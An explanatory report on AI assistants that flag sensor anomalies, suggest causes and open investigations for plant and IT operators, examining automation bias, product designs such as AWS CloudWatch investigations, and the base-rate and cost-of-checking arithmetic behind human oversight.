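# AI assistants that prompt operators to interpret sensor readings and open investigations: evidence on human oversight

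## What a monitoring assistant does and what the operator is there for

A monitoring assistant is AI software that reads data from a plant, a utility or a computer system and gives the operator flags, questions, suggested causes or suggested steps. The operator is the person on duty who watches the system and decides what to do about it, such as an analyst in a security team or an on-call engineer in computer operations. Operators have worked for decades with alarms, which signal that a value has crossed a threshold and leave the interpretation to them. An assistant does part of the interpretation, so the operator spends less time working out what the readings mean and more time judging whether the software is right. Much of the research on these systems examines whether operators actually make that judgment and what helps them do so.

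### A tank that loses pressure

*Enhancing Control Room Operator Decision Making* (2024) describes an assistant that Mietkiewicz, Abbas and colleagues built for a simulated formaldehyde plant with 80 alarms and a control-room display. The plant's methanol tank is an example of how the assistant and the operator divide the work. A pump sends liquid methanol from the tank to the rest of the plant. Nitrogen flows in to fill the space above the liquid, and a controller in automatic mode sets that flow, normally at about 3.9 to 4 cubic metres an hour. The tank pressure should stay between 101,200 and 102,600 pascals, close to atmospheric pressure.

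If the nitrogen stops while the pump keeps running, the pressure in the tank falls. *Managing the unexpected* (Amazu, Mietkiewicz and colleagues, 2025), which used the same simulator, ranks the possible outcomes from a safe tank, through air in the tank and a shutdown, to implosion. There is little room for delay, since the critical threshold in the assistant's model is 96,800 pascals, just over four per cent below the bottom of the safe range.

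If the nitrogen supply fails, sensors register the flow and pressure, a local controller reads them, and the control system puts the values on the operator's screen. AI can be used at several points along this path. *Principles for the secure integration of artificial intelligence in operational technology*, guidance that the American and Australian cyber-security agencies CISA and ASD's ACSC issued with seven others in December 2025, places small predictive models in some controllers, further predictive models in the supervisory systems behind the screen, and large language models mostly in the business network, where they work on exported data. On a plain display, though, no software has judged the values, and it is up to the operator to look at them.

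A low-pressure alarm sounds when the pressure crosses a limit that an engineer set long before the shift began. The consultancy exida's page *Alarm Management* explains each phrase of the definition in the industry standard ISA-18.2, which describes an alarm as a signal to the operator of a malfunction, deviation or abnormal condition that requires a timely response. This definition excludes limits that only log data, messages for maintenance technicians and notices that a pump has stopped in normal operation. The machine only compares the pressure with the limit, so the operator must work out why the pressure is low, how much time there is and what to do about it.

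An anomaly flag can come earlier, because the flow drops before the pressure has fallen far. It is a notice that readings depart from a normal pattern, whether or not any of them has crossed a limit. Many assistants learn the pattern from past data. Mietkiewicz and colleagues derived theirs from expert knowledge and the physics of the tank, which they wrote into a Bayesian network, a web of variables joined by conditional probabilities. In that network automatic mode goes with a flow near 4 cubic metres an hour. A low flow with the controller still in automatic is a contradiction, and the assistant measures it like this:

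conf(ε) = log [ P(ε₁) × … × P(εₙ) / P(ε₁, …, εₙ) ]

Here ε₁ to εₙ are the readings. The numerator is the probability of seeing them together if they were independent, and the denominator is the probability the model assigns to the actual combination. A result above zero raises the flag. As an invented example, suppose automatic mode has a probability of 0.9 and low flow has a probability of 0.06, so the numerator is 0.054. If the model gives the pair a probability of 0.01, the ratio is 5.4 and its logarithm is positive, which raises the flag.

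At this point the software has flagged the readings as inconsistent with one another. The operator decides whether the inconsistency matters for the tank, and often it does not. The assistant's positive predictive value is the share of its flags that point to a real problem. If it raises twenty flags in a month and five come from real faults, the value is 25 per cent.

The assistant then proposes a hypothesis, a possible cause of the readings. It adds a candidate fault to the evidence and computes the measure again. If the result drops below zero, the fault accounts for the contradiction. (In the invented example, a fault that has a probability of 0.01 and produces this pair of readings nine times in ten lowers the ratio to 0.06.) For the failed nitrogen supply, the assistant first suggests the control valve, because the early readings fit a faulty valve and a failed supply equally well.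 It checks again ten seconds later, finds that the flow is still too low, and changes the suggested cause to the primary supply.

The software has now picked a cause, but from a list its builders wrote. Both tank faults that Mietkiewicz and colleagues describe are failures to deliver nitrogen. Neither is a flow meter that reads too low, so an operator would have to think of that possibility without the software suggesting it.

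An assistant can also ask the operator a question, for instance whether anyone has shut the nitrogen line for maintenance. *A Conceptual Framework for AI-based Decision Systems in Critical Infrastructures* (Leyli-abadi, Bessa and colleagues, 2025) includes questions among the ways to make people reflect or contribute, and gives the example of asking whether a recommended action fits what the operator already knows. A question still steers the operator somewhat, because the software has selected which fact to ask about and so which causes come to mind. The operator has to find the answer and also notice when the question is the wrong one. Cognitive forcing is stricter, because the interface makes people think before they see or accept the AI's answer. For example, the tank operator might have to enter a suspected cause before the words "primary supply" appear.

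Some commercial platforms, though not the simulator's assistant, then open an investigation, which is a case that collects evidence and possible causes until someone closes it. The tank's case would contain the pressure curve, the time of the alarm, both hypotheses and the operator's answer. The software determines whether an event gets a case and which readings count as evidence. Information that doesn't come from a sensor, such as a phone call from the yard, is included only if the operator adds it.

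For the action itself, the tank assistant looks ten minutes ahead in one-minute steps and computes the expected utility of each option *a*:

EU(a) = Σ U(a, h) × P(h | ε)

The sum runs over the possible states *h* of the tank. P(h | ε) is the probability of a state given the readings, and U(a, h) is the value of taking action *a* in that state. The values were set beforehand and reflect costs in money; the model puts the cost of a tank explosion at about a million dollars. The assistant recommends the action with the highest total, which here is switching to the backup nitrogen supply. The switch takes two minutes, during which the flow is at most 1.5 cubic metres an hour, so the assistant also advises slowing the pump until the pressure recovers. The network yields only a range for the pump's power. A second program, which learned by trial and error, proposes an exact figure, but if that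 figure lies outside the range, the operator gets the range instead. The operator decides whether to follow the advice and works the controls.

The pressure returns and the alarm clears, so the case looks finished, but the primary supply is still broken. Software can establish that the readings are normal again, but an investigation should close only when a person has accepted an explanation and arranged the repair. That explanation may also affect how the assistant behaves later, since Leyli-abadi and colleagues want assistants to learn from operators' feedback, and an assistant can learn from a wrong explanation as easily as from a right one.

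### Informing, recommending and acting

The tank assistant recommends an action and waits for the operator to respond. A less autonomous assistant would only report that the nitrogen flow is too low for automatic mode. A more autonomous one might announce the switch to the backup supply and carry it out after thirty seconds unless the operator cancels. The difference matters most when the operator is busy elsewhere, because an assistant that only informs or recommends then changes nothing in the tank, while one that acts unless stopped makes the switch even if the operator hasn't read the message.

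Leyli-abadi and colleagues, whose framework covers power grids, railways and air traffic, classify the division of work between human and AI somewhat differently. Their category "AI-assisted full human control" covers both informing and recommending. The AI may gather and combine information and even select options, but the human carries out every action. Under "joint human-AI decision-making", both can observe, decide and act, so each must be kept informed of what the other is doing. Under "full AI-based control", the AI runs simple, self-contained functions that the operator combines, and people have to take back control when a fault occurs.

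This scheme has no separate category for automation that acts unless the operator objects, which could occur under joint decision-making or full AI-based control. The US nuclear regulator's review guidance calls this "operation by exception". Higgins, O'Hara and Hughes (2020), in *Safety Evaluations of Adaptive Automation*, list it separately from "operation by consent", in which the automation waits for the operator's approval.

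A single product can mix these arrangements. *A Unified Framework for Human AI Collaboration in Security Operations Centers* (2025) gives the example of a security tool that starts isolating infected machines by itself but waits for an analyst to confirm before it touches critical servers or privileged accounts. In *Analyzing State of Operators and the Impact of AI-Enhanced Decision Support*, Abbas, Amazu and colleagues (2024) foresee a version of the tank assistant that would ask for approval and then run the recovery itself.

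The appeal of letting tools act alone is speed. *Agentic Architecture of Information Systems. The AAM/5C Model* (2026), a book on computer operations, gives illustrative, not measured, repair times of 10 to 30 minutes when tools suggest actions and 1 to 5 minutes when they act alone. It limits independent action to predefined, reversible steps. That is a sensible test, but a reversible step can still have effects that can't be undone. An operator can switch the tank back from the backup supply but can't restore the nitrogen it missed during the two-minute switch.

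### Why a person stays in charge

Automation suits some tasks well. Higgins and colleagues would give a task to a machine when it needs a very fast response, endless repetition or very precise control. Holding a tank at constant pressure is such a task, and the controller does it without help under ordinary conditions, but operators are needed when something unusual happens.

Sensors fail, and a flow meter stuck at a low value gives the assistant the same flow reading as a dead nitrogen line. CISA and ASD's ACSC therefore advise plants to train staff to check AI output against other instruments and their own senses. At the tank, the operator can look at the pressure or send a colleague to the pipe. Plants also change, and the agencies warn of model drift, the loss of accuracy when new data no longer resemble a model's training data. If the plant fits a larger pump, the nitrogen flow that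 used to be normal is now too low, and the old pattern contains no sign of this.

Some facts are available only on site. Amazu and colleagues explain that plants seldom automate the recovery from safety alarms because the possible causes vary so much. In another scenario on the same simulator, a cooling-water fault cannot be repaired from the control room, and the assistant advises the operator to call the supervisor, who sends a field operator to the equipment. Higgins and colleagues similarly hold that, as a general rule, functions should go to people where reliable performance needs human knowledge and judgement.

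Someone must also answer for the decision. Leyli-abadi and colleagues point out that in air traffic management, human operators bear the ultimate responsibility for safety, whatever tools they use. CISA and ASD's ACSC say that large language models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions" in industrial plants, because they can produce plausible but false information.

These are reasons to want a competent person at the desk, but being there does not by itself make someone competent. Higgins and colleagues list awareness itself as one reason to give people tasks. An operator who has had nothing to do with the tank for six hours is poorly prepared to take over when the software fails.

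### What can go wrong between them

Situation awareness is the operator's grasp of what the system is doing, why, and what it will do next. Amazu, Mietkiewicz and colleagues (2024), in *Experiment data*, divide it into perception, comprehension and projection. At the tank, perception is seeing that the nitrogen flow is near zero while the pressure drops. Comprehension is understanding that the pump removes liquid faster than gas replaces it. Projection is knowing roughly when the pressure will leave the safe range, and that the backup supply will take two minutes to help. An operator can follow the assistant's steps correctly with perception alone, but will be stuck if the steps don't work.

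Automation bias is the tendency to give an automated system's output more weight than the available evidence warrants. In the earlier example, the assistant names the control valve for the first ten seconds. An operator shows the bias if they then treat the valve as the established cause and dismiss later readings that point to the supply. Following advice that later proves wrong does not by itself show bias, since whether the operator was biased depends on the other evidence available at the time.

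The bias can lead to two opposite mistakes. A commission error is acting on a wrong automated output even though other evidence contradicts it. Say the flow meter sticks at a low value while the nitrogen flows normally. The assistant recommends switching to the backup supply, and the operator does so despite a steady pressure reading of 102,000 pascals. The switch cuts off the tank's nitrogen for two minutes, causing the problem the advice was meant to fix.

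An omission error is missing a problem because the automated system did not point it out. Suppose instead that the meter sticks at 4 cubic metres an hour while the real flow falls, and that the assistant raises no flag because the reading is consistent with automatic mode. The pressure is visibly falling on the screen but has not reached the alarm limit, so an operator who waits for a flag before looking will miss it. Operators may wait because checking takes time and usually turns up nothing, not because they are lazy.

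All of this is harder during an alarm flood, when alarms arrive faster than an operator can deal with them. exida gives ten or more alarms in ten minutes as an example. Stopping the methanol pump to save the tank could trigger an alarm flood, because the heater, reactor and absorber downstream all depend on that flow. *Alarm Management* (2022), a technical bulletin from the US National Institutes of Health, describes how overwhelmed operators unintentionally miss or ignore important alarms. A single suggested cause is very useful to an operator during a flood, but that is also when the operator has the least time to check it against the other readings.

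## Product documentation: how platforms present questions, hypotheses and investigations

How much an operator checks under time pressure depends partly on what the screen shows. If the readings behind a suggested cause are already visible, a glance may be enough to check them, but a busy operator may well skip readings that are three clicks away. Most makers of monitoring assistants publish little about their screens. Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud-computing business, is an exception. It has a public manual for CloudWatch investigations, an assistant in CloudWatch, the service that AWS customers use to monitor their software. The operators are mostly on-call engineers, and the readings, known as telemetry, include event logs, records of recent changes, and measurements such as processor load.

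AWS previewed the assistant in December 2024, released it in June 2025, and added incident reports and guided questions that autumn. The *Document history*, which runs to 18 November 2026, lists only changes to the assistant's permissions since then, so the procedure has stayed much the same for a year.

### Starting an investigation

An engineer can start an investigation by hand from a graph. In AWS's *Create an investigation*, the engineer selects the graph of a metric or alarm, chooses Investigate, names the case and checks the start time of the trouble, which the software fills in. According to AWS's *Now in GA* (2025), engineers can start investigations from more than 80 consoles, the control pages for individual services. An engineer who starts from a graph has at least one raw reading on the screen before the AI offers any interpretation.

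An investigation can also begin in a chat, when the engineer types a question such as "Why is my Lambda function slow today?" (Lambda runs small programs on demand). The assistant may ask follow-up questions and run a health check before asking whether to open an investigation. By then the engineer has described the symptom but may not have looked at any readings.

In the third case, an engineer sets an alarm in advance to open an investigation whenever it goes off, so nobody needs to be present. The assistant can then search the telemetry and write its hypotheses before anyone opens the page. This saves time when an alarm goes off at night, but a suggested cause may be the first thing the engineer reads about the incident.

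Automatic investigations don't cover everything. AWS's *CloudWatch investigations* limits an account to two active investigations at once and 150 a month. If forty alarms go off together, most won't have an investigation of their own, and the engineer has to remember that the assistant isn't looking into them.

### Observations, hypotheses and the Accept button

AWS's *View and continue an open investigation* describes two main panes. The Feed holds the findings so far, beginning with the metric or alarm that started the investigation, and the Suggestions tab holds what the assistant proposes to add. A suggestion can be an observation (other telemetry that might be related) or a hypothesis about the cause. The AI writes both in ordinary language.

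Observations are fairly easy to check. The operator can expand the graph in place or open it in the console. If the observation came from a log search, the product shows the query, and the operator can edit it and run it again. This is the most thorough check in the product, because a wider search can find entries that the assistant's search left out.

A hypothesis takes more effort to check, because its supporting data appear only when the operator chooses Show reasoning. These are the data the software used to form the hypothesis, so they may not include a reading that contradicts it. When a hypothesis involves several resources, the assistant also draws them as connected nodes. AWS's *Understanding hypothesis visualizations* recommends the diagram as a way to grasp a problem "without reading lengthy text explanations". But the lines between the nodes are part of the hypothesis, so an operator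 who looks only at the diagram sees the assistant's conclusion again without seeing the data behind it.

The operator can accept or discard each suggestion, and AWS describes no requirement to open the data first. A discarded suggestion moves to its own tab, from which the operator can restore it. An accepted one joins the Feed, and the assistant uses it to direct the rest of its search. (The buttons appear only after an administrator has configured the service. Without that setup the assistant runs once, displays its suggestions and stops.)

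This steering is useful when the accepted suggestion is right, but it can mislead the engineer when the suggestion is wrong. Suppose a network fault slows a website, the assistant suggests an overloaded database, and the engineer accepts. The assistant then looks harder at the database and finds slow queries, which the network fault would also produce. The engineer sees four database findings in the Feed and takes them for independent evidence, although the assistant found them because the engineer had accepted its first suggestion. AWS doesn't publish how strongly an accepted item affects the search, so it is hard to judge how often this would happen.

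In a blog post about a newer product, AWS names confirmation bias as a common reason for slow investigations, in which an engineer forms a theory, finds one piece of supporting evidence and stops looking. A button that narrows the search after the user agrees once could have the same effect.

It is also unclear whether clicking Accept means that a suggestion is worth pursuing or that it is true. In *Investigate and remediate operational issues with Amazon Q Developer (in preview)*, the announcement of the 2024 preview, the AWS employee Donnie Prakoso demonstrates the product on a slow application. One hypothesis is that a database table is rejecting requests because they exceed its capacity. Prakoso finds that this "makes sense" and accepts it. He then opens a runbook (a prepared repair script), previews its effects and runs it to change the table's capacity. He checks the repair more carefully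 than the diagnosis. Making sense is a weak test of a hypothesis, since a language model's wrong answers usually make sense too. A graph of rejected requests would have been a better test. But this was a demonstration, and an engineer handling a real outage might have opened the graph.

### A cause that nobody proposed

When the real cause is not on the list, the operator can add a metric from another service's console, and the assistant scans again with the new data. This works if the operator already suspects something and knows which metric would reveal it. The operator can also type a note into the Feed. AWS describes no way for operators to enter their own hypothesis and have the assistant test it alongside the others.

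The gap matters more once the operator wants an incident report, which managers and colleagues will read. The assistant will not generate one until the operator has accepted at least one hypothesis, and according to AWS's *Generate a report from an investigation*, the root-cause analysis builds on the accepted hypotheses. AWS's *Generate incident reports* adds that the hypothesis "doesn't need to be 100% accurate". That is reasonable when a hypothesis is roughly right, but an engineer who thinks that every hypothesis is wrong still has to accept one and then correct the record by adding text. An option to reject them all and name another cause would avoid this.

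### "AI-derived facts"

Before writing the report, the assistant extracts what AWS calls AI-derived facts. AWS's *Incident report terminology* defines one as information that the AI system considers "objectively true or highly probable", and adds that people should verify it, especially for critical decisions. AWS's *Understanding AI-derived facts in incident reports* gives the example of a database that ran out of available connections eight minutes before an incident. An operator can check the timing against a graph, but checking whether the shortage caused the incident is much harder. A reader who sees the two events together under a root cause heading will probably assume that it did.

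AWS warns that the AI may find correlations without establishing causes, that failures at outside suppliers may not appear in the telemetry, and that the AI often performs poorly on kinds of failure absent from its training data. It advises operators to treat the facts as starting points. However, the word "fact" suggests an established finding, and colleagues who read only the finished report may never see the advice.

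AWS also writes that human verification turns hypotheses into facts. It lists comparisons with known service behaviour, good practice and past incidents as the checks, but doesn't say which person makes them. The operator's part is to review the facts and then choose Generate report. The operator can open the evidence for each fact with View details, but this is again optional. Even an operator who checked every fact would not have checked the whole report, because the assistant also draws on other information from the investigation.

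To correct a fact, AWS recommends adding text, such as an incident ticket, from which the AI revises its facts or infers new ones. It calls direct editing a last resort, since an edited fact may no longer match the timeline. Nobody can edit or add facts once the investigation has ended. A separate function, Report assessment, lists gaps in the data, but an operator still has to find any wrong conclusion drawn from complete data.

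### The questions

The assistant asks the operator most of its questions at this late stage, in a guided version of the "five whys", a technique in which each answer prompts the next "why". One example in AWS's *Using 5 Whys analysis in incident reports* starts with errors in an online shop. The shop could not reach its database because the database had no free connections. A batch job had left many connections open because its error handling did not cover that case, and the programmers had missed this because their code reviews did not check for it.

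Telemetry could supply the first three answers but not the last, since no metric records what a team looks for in a code review. The questions therefore also draw out knowledge that only people have, and they need more than a yes or no answer. The assistant marks whether a suggested answer is based on facts or inference. AWS also warns users against following a single chain when an incident has several causes.

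The order of the steps is less helpful. For each "why", the assistant first suggests an answer, and it may fill in obvious answers itself. The operator then adds context, the assistant rewords the reply, and the operator confirms it. Under cognitive forcing, the operator would answer first. AWS's version is faster, but a tired engineer can complete much of it just by agreeing. Because the exchange normally happens while the engineer prepares the report, it may also come too late to affect the repair.

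When the AWS assistant runs out of leads, it displays a message that it has finished the investigation. The investigation stays open until the operator chooses "End investigation". The operator can add a final note but does not have to explain the fault, and can reopen the investigation if the problem returns.

### A newer agent that investigates by itself

AWS also sells a more independent product, AWS Ops Agent (formerly DevOps Agent), which starts work as soon as an alert or support ticket arrives. According to AWS's *Autonomous incident response*, it decides within seconds whether the incident belongs to an existing investigation, usually looking back 20 minutes. If an operator notices that it has wrongly joined two incidents, they can separate them. The agent can then plan an investigation, collect findings and determine a root cause without anyone accepting or discarding each step.

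Operators give approval mainly at the repair stage. The agent proposes an exact operation, its target and the steps for undoing it, and AWS states that nothing runs until the operator approves. This protects the system from unapproved changes, but it protects less well against a wrong diagnosis, because an operator who joins at the end has to judge a repair without having followed the evidence for it.

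Some recent additions make it easier to read only the conclusion. Since August 2026, a Summary tab has shown the impact, suspected cause and supporting evidence, while the full record sits in a Timeline tab. AWS's *Document history* for Ops Agent lists a "Fast agent", documented in late November, that presents a preliminary root cause while the main investigation continues. In the methanol tank of the simulated plant, the first suggestion was wrong for ten seconds, but an early answer from the Fast agent could stay on the screen for much longer.

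Other additions give the operator more influence. AWS's *What's new* explains that operators can send a message to a running investigation to redirect it or supply missing information. They can also fork it, starting a second line of inquiry from any point in the timeline without changing the original. Of the features in AWS's documentation, forking best addresses the problem of a cause the system hasn't proposed, because operators can investigate their own idea separately, though they still have to think of it themselves.

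### Four industrial products

Makers of industrial assistants mostly publish press releases and product pages, so the descriptions below come from the vendors. In September 2026, the Texas company ControlRooms launched troubleshooting agents for chemical and energy plants. In October, TwinThread (2026) announced its Anomaly Action Center, which ranks anomalies for plant staff. The automation supplier ABB offers Augmented Operator, a suite for control rooms. Emerson's *Ovation AI Agents* describes assistants for power stations and waterworks, some of which are not yet released.

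| Product | What it flags | What it takes from the operator | What it leaves to the operator |
|---|---|---|---|
| ControlRooms agents | Departures from a learned pattern across thousands of variables | Spoken or typed observations | Acting on the proposed solution |
| TwinThread Anomaly Action Center | Anomalies in equipment and processes, in order of persistence and severity | No questions described | Resolving the anomaly |
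| ABB Augmented Operator | Subtle changes in the process before an alarm | Searches of past events and changes to simulate | Choosing the action |
| Emerson Sequence Assistant | Stalled steps and abnormal conditions during startup and shutdown | No questions described | Taking the recommended next step |

ABB's page comes closest to describing a product built around questions. Its three parts are headed "What went wrong?", "Has it happened before?" and "What happens if…?" The software answers the first by detecting changes and helps with the second by searching past events. For the third, the operator proposes an adjustment and the software simulates the result, so the operator's idea comes first, at least here. ABB claims that this brings "certainty to simulations", which is too strong, because a simulation that relies on a faulty flow meter will be wrong too. ABB also lists reduced reliance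 on manual interpretation as a benefit. This probably saves time, but it also leaves operators less practised.

Emerson says that its agents keep operators "firmly in control" and that the Sequence Assistant tells them exactly what is wrong and what to do next. These claims are in some tension, because an operator can refuse the advice but needs an independent reason to do so. Emerson says the assistant explains why a step is not progressing. That explanation could supply such a reason if it includes the readings, but Emerson doesn't specify on the page whether it does.

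TwinThread ranks anomalies, which helps when a large company has more of them than its staff can examine, but the order then determines what people look at. Ranking by persistence makes sense for slow wear in a pump, but a nitrogen supply failure that began a minute ago could reach the top only through its severity. TwinThread also advertises that engineers can automate future responses. If the first diagnosis was wrong, the automation will repeat the mistake.

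ControlRooms gives operators the clearest way to report information that no sensor records. They can describe a smell or a noise by voice, and the agents use it in their reasoning. Another agent drafts the summary for the next shift, replacing notes that ControlRooms calls spotty, perhaps fairly. The new shift may then know about the previous one only from the AI's draft, which will omit any anomaly that both the software and the previous operator missed. ControlRooms claims that its product cuts through false positives, but it gives no figure for them. The figures it does publish cover deployment and financial results: more than 30 plants, tens of millions of dollars in benefits, and one customer's projection of $25 million in additional earnings by 2030.

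### A design in which operators grade the assistant

None of these vendors describes a way for operators to record whether each of the assistant's suggestions was right. A design for CERN, the particle-physics laboratory near Geneva, includes one. *Proposal of an AI-Based Support Assistant for the ALICE-FIT Detector Setup* (Mermer, Muszyński and colleagues, 2025) describes a planned assistant for the people who monitor the Fast Interaction Trigger, a detector that the ALICE experiment needs to collect data. If some of its channels deliver poor data, the cause may be a brief communication glitch, a wrong setting or broken hardware, and the operator has to consult several tools to find out which.

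The assistant would detect anomalies with simple statistics and rules, such as a reading's distance from its recent median. A separate program would grade their severity, and a language model would turn the result into advice but could not change the grade. The model would draw on approved procedures and past incidents, and each answer would include the passages it used, with their version and date. An operator could therefore catch advice based on an outdated procedure, which is harder when a summary has no sources.

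In the pilot, the assistant could only read data. Later it might propose pre-approved commands, with a reason and a preview of the operations. The operator would have to confirm each command, and the control software would then independently check that conditions were safe. This check would still work if operators stopped paying attention and confirmed everything.

Operators would mark each suggestion "Correct", "Partially Correct" or "Incorrect", and a chart would show the accuracy rate over time. These grades are more informative than Accept and Discard, because a suggestion can be worth pursuing and still turn out to be wrong. But they record what operators believe, and an operator with automation bias will mark wrong suggestions as correct, so the measured accuracy could rise as oversight gets worse. The grades would be more reliable if an expert regraded some suggestions after the cause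 was known. The chart would omit problems that the assistant missed, since there would be no suggestion to grade.

Mermer and colleagues propose a second measure, the number of manual interventions per shift, and hope it will fall as a sign of lighter workload. This measure has a similar weakness, because the number would also fall if operators stopped intervening when they should. The plan also includes questionnaires on trust and workload, and a comparison of diagnosis times with and without the assistant. It is a proposal and reports no results.

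### What manuals leave out

A manual describes what operators can do, but not how often they do it. AWS's instructions, for example, describe a Show reasoning button but give no figures on how many engineers press it before accepting a hypothesis, or how long they look at the reasoning. This optional check is adequate if nearly all engineers use it, but if only one in ten does, the product works in practice as though the button were missing.

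The manuals also describe assistants whose suggestions are mostly helpful, but the performance figures come from the sellers. When AWS announced the general release of Ops Agent, it wrote that customers and partners had reported 94 per cent accuracy in finding root causes, and repairs up to 75 per cent faster, which is a best case. The accuracy figure is hard to interpret without knowing who decided what the true cause was. If the same engineers had already accepted the agent's explanation, their agreement is weak evidence that it was right. Even at 94 per cent accuracy, six investigations in a hundred would end with the wrong cause, which the operator is there to catch.

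Press releases also leave out most of a product. TwinThread and Emerson may well have screens that prompt operators for their own view or display contrary readings, even though their press releases don't mention them. A buyer has reason to ask about these functions before buying, and could also request a trial in which some suggestions are deliberately wrong, with a record of which readings the operators opened before they agreed.

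## Theory: base rates, the cost of checking and shared errors

How far an operator should trust a particular flag depends on how rare real faults are, as well as on the accuracy the seller reports. When almost every reading is normal, even a small error rate among the normal readings can produce more false flags than there are faults. This is true however alert or well trained the operator is.

### Why most flags are false

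Three numbers determine the positive predictive value (PPV) of an assistant's flags:

PPV = (b × h) / [b × h + (1 − b) × f]

Here b is the base rate, the share of readings that come from real faults. The assistant flags a share h of those, and f is the false-alarm rate, the share of normal readings it flags.

Suppose a plant takes 10,000 readings a day, 5 of which come from real faults, and the assistant detects 95 per cent of faults. On average it flags 4.75 real faults a day. With a false-alarm rate of 1 per cent, it also flags about 100 normal readings a day, so only about 4.5 per cent of its flags are real. A false-alarm rate of 0.1 per cent would reduce the false flags to about 10 a day and raise the share of real flags to 32 per cent.

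Even the first assistant's flags are informative, since each raises the chance of a fault about ninetyfold, from 0.05 to 4.5 per cent. But an operator who has just investigated twenty flags and found no faults is unlikely to think the next one is informative.

The problem is worse in computer security, where operators search far more data. Axelsson (2000), in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, imagined a small network that writes a million log records a day and suffers two intrusions, each affecting about ten records. Even if the software detected every intrusion, its false-alarm rate would have to be about one in 100,000 for two thirds of the alarms to be real. Detecting only 70 per cent of intrusions would lower that share only to 58 per cent, but a false-alarm rate of one in a thousand would lower it to about 2 per cent, even with every intrusion detected.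 Parasuraman, Hancock and Olofinboba (1997), in *Alarm Effectiveness in Driver-centered Collision-Warning Systems*, made the same point about cars, where collisions are so rare that most warnings from a good system will be false.

The 32 per cent figure assumed that false alarms fell while detection stayed at 95 per cent, which requires a better detector. With an existing assistant, a plant can usually change only the threshold for raising a flag. Signal detection theory, the standard mathematics for such decisions, distinguishes between how well a detector tells faults from noise and how readily it raises an alarm. The table varies only the second, and assumes that the assistant's scores for normal and faulty readings follow two bell curves of equal width.

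| Threshold | Normal readings flagged | Faults detected | Flags a day | Flags that are real | Faults missed in 100 days (of 500) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loose | 5% | 99% | 505 | 1% | 5 |
| Middle | 1% | 95% | 105 | 4.5% | 25 |
| Strict | 0.1% | 81% | 14 | 29% | 95 |

Designers of safety alarms usually prefer loose thresholds because a missed event seems worse than a false alarm, but this reasoning holds only if operators can check every flag. An operator with time for 30 flags a day would reach about 136 of the 500 faults with the middle threshold, if they chose flags at random, and about 405 with the strict threshold, because they could check every flag. *Dual-Task Performance Consequences of Imperfect Alerting Associated With a Cockpit Display of Traffic Information* (Wickens and Colcombe, 2007) cites a related theoretical result by Sorkin and Woods, that a person with an alarm may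 do better than the person alone only when the false-alarm rate is fairly low.

As a compromise, the assistant could grade the flags by marking the 14 strongest as urgent and listing the other 91 separately. Fewer than one in a hundred of the flags on the second list would be real.

The formula treats every reading as a separate event, but this is rarely true in plants and networks. A real fault can disturb hundreds of readings, and one badly calibrated sensor can raise a hundred false flags in an afternoon. Axelsson partly allowed for this by counting ten log records as one event. The formula also uses a single base rate, although faults are probably more common during a startup than on a quiet night.

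### When a check is worth making

When the assistant suggests a cause or an action, the operator can accept it at once or check it first. Let p be the probability that the suggestion is right, and L the loss from acting on a wrong one. A check costs c and catches a wrong suggestion with probability d.

Expected loss without a check: (1 − p) × L

Expected loss with a check: c + (1 − p) × (1 − d) × L

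The check pays when the second amount is smaller, which simplifies to:

d × (1 − p) × L > c

AWS reported 94 per cent accuracy for Ops Agent. If a wrong repair prolongs an outage by 120 minutes and a five-minute check catches 80 per cent of wrong suggestions, the check saves 0.8 × 0.06 × 120 = 5.76 minutes on average, slightly more than the time it takes. At 95 per cent accuracy, it would save 4.8 minutes, slightly less than it takes. Few operators know an assistant's accuracy to within one percentage point, so in cases like this they cannot use the rule to decide whether to check. The rule is more useful for showing what would change the decision. If a wrong repair prolonged the outage by ten hours instead of two, the check would clearly be worth making at either accuracy.

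The rule also works for comparing checks. A one-minute glance that catches 30 per cent of wrong suggestions saves 2.16 minutes, for a net gain of 1.16 minutes. The five-minute check has a net gain of only 0.76 minutes, but it is the better choice when twice as much is at stake.

The probability d is hard to know, and it may be low. *Delegation and Verification under AI* (Huang, Xiao and Vishnoi, 2026) shows how to estimate it from work records, using the example of a clinician who diagnosed 38 cases. The clinician was fully correct in 44.7 per cent of cases when working alone and in 39.5 per cent when given the AI's output. The AI alone was fully correct in 36.8 per cent. Under the paper's model, these figures imply that the clinician detected only about 9 per cent of the AI's errors. This is weak evidence because it comes from one person and 38 cases, but if d were that low, the check in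 the outage example would be worth doing only if it took less than about 40 seconds.

The simple form of the rule assumes that checking never leads the operator to reject a correct suggestion. If the operator rejects 5 per cent of correct suggestions after checking, and each rejection wastes 20 minutes, the expected time lost to checking rises by 0.94 minutes, which is enough to reverse the result in the first example. The rule also assumes that catching an error avoids the whole loss. Huang and colleagues' model is more realistic because a worker who finds an error has to redo the task and may fail at it.

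Flags need a different calculation, because the alternative to checking a doubtful flag is usually to ignore it. Schuler (2024), in *Navigating Imperfect Automation*, a dissertation on how people respond to alarms, compares the expected value of checking an alarm, acting on it unchecked and ignoring it. Checking is best when the positive predictive value lies between two limits:

check cost / (value of a hit + cost of a miss) < PPV < 1 − check cost / (value of a correct rejection + cost of a false alarm)

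When all four outcomes matter equally and the loss from checking is half the gain from a hit, the operator should ignore an alarm with less than a 25 per cent chance of being true, act at once on one above 75 per cent, and check anything in between. In a plant, a miss usually does far more harm than a check, so the lower limit falls and even an alarm that is almost certainly false can be worth checking. For example, if an alarm has a 4.5 per cent chance of being true, a five-minute check saves time on average when catching the fault saves more than about 110 minutes.

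Schuler's derivation assumes that a check always reveals the truth. This held in the accompanying experiments, where participants could look at images that always showed whether a threat was present. But an operator who checks a flag against a faulty flow meter may get the wrong answer.

### Why operators check less than the rule advises

The company and the operator can apply the same rule and get different answers because they don't bear the same losses. Suppose the 120-minute outage affects the operator about as much as 30 minutes of extra work. The check is then worth 1.44 minutes to the operator but still takes five. Huang and colleagues build their model around this difference. In their main numerical example, the difference between success and failure is worth 14 units to the worker and 26 to the institution, which also counts only 30 per cent of the worker's effort as a loss to itself.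 The simulated workers have no biases and know exactly how accurate the AI is, yet some check less than the institution would want.

Huang and colleagues also find that a better AI can make results worse. Workers in their model choose between doing a task themselves and handing it to the AI, and making the AI slightly more attractive can switch them entirely from one to the other. A worker who is poor at checking may then go straight from careful manual work to accepting the AI's output unchecked. This result assumes the worker could do the whole task alone, which is true of diagnosing a slow website but not of reading a million log records.

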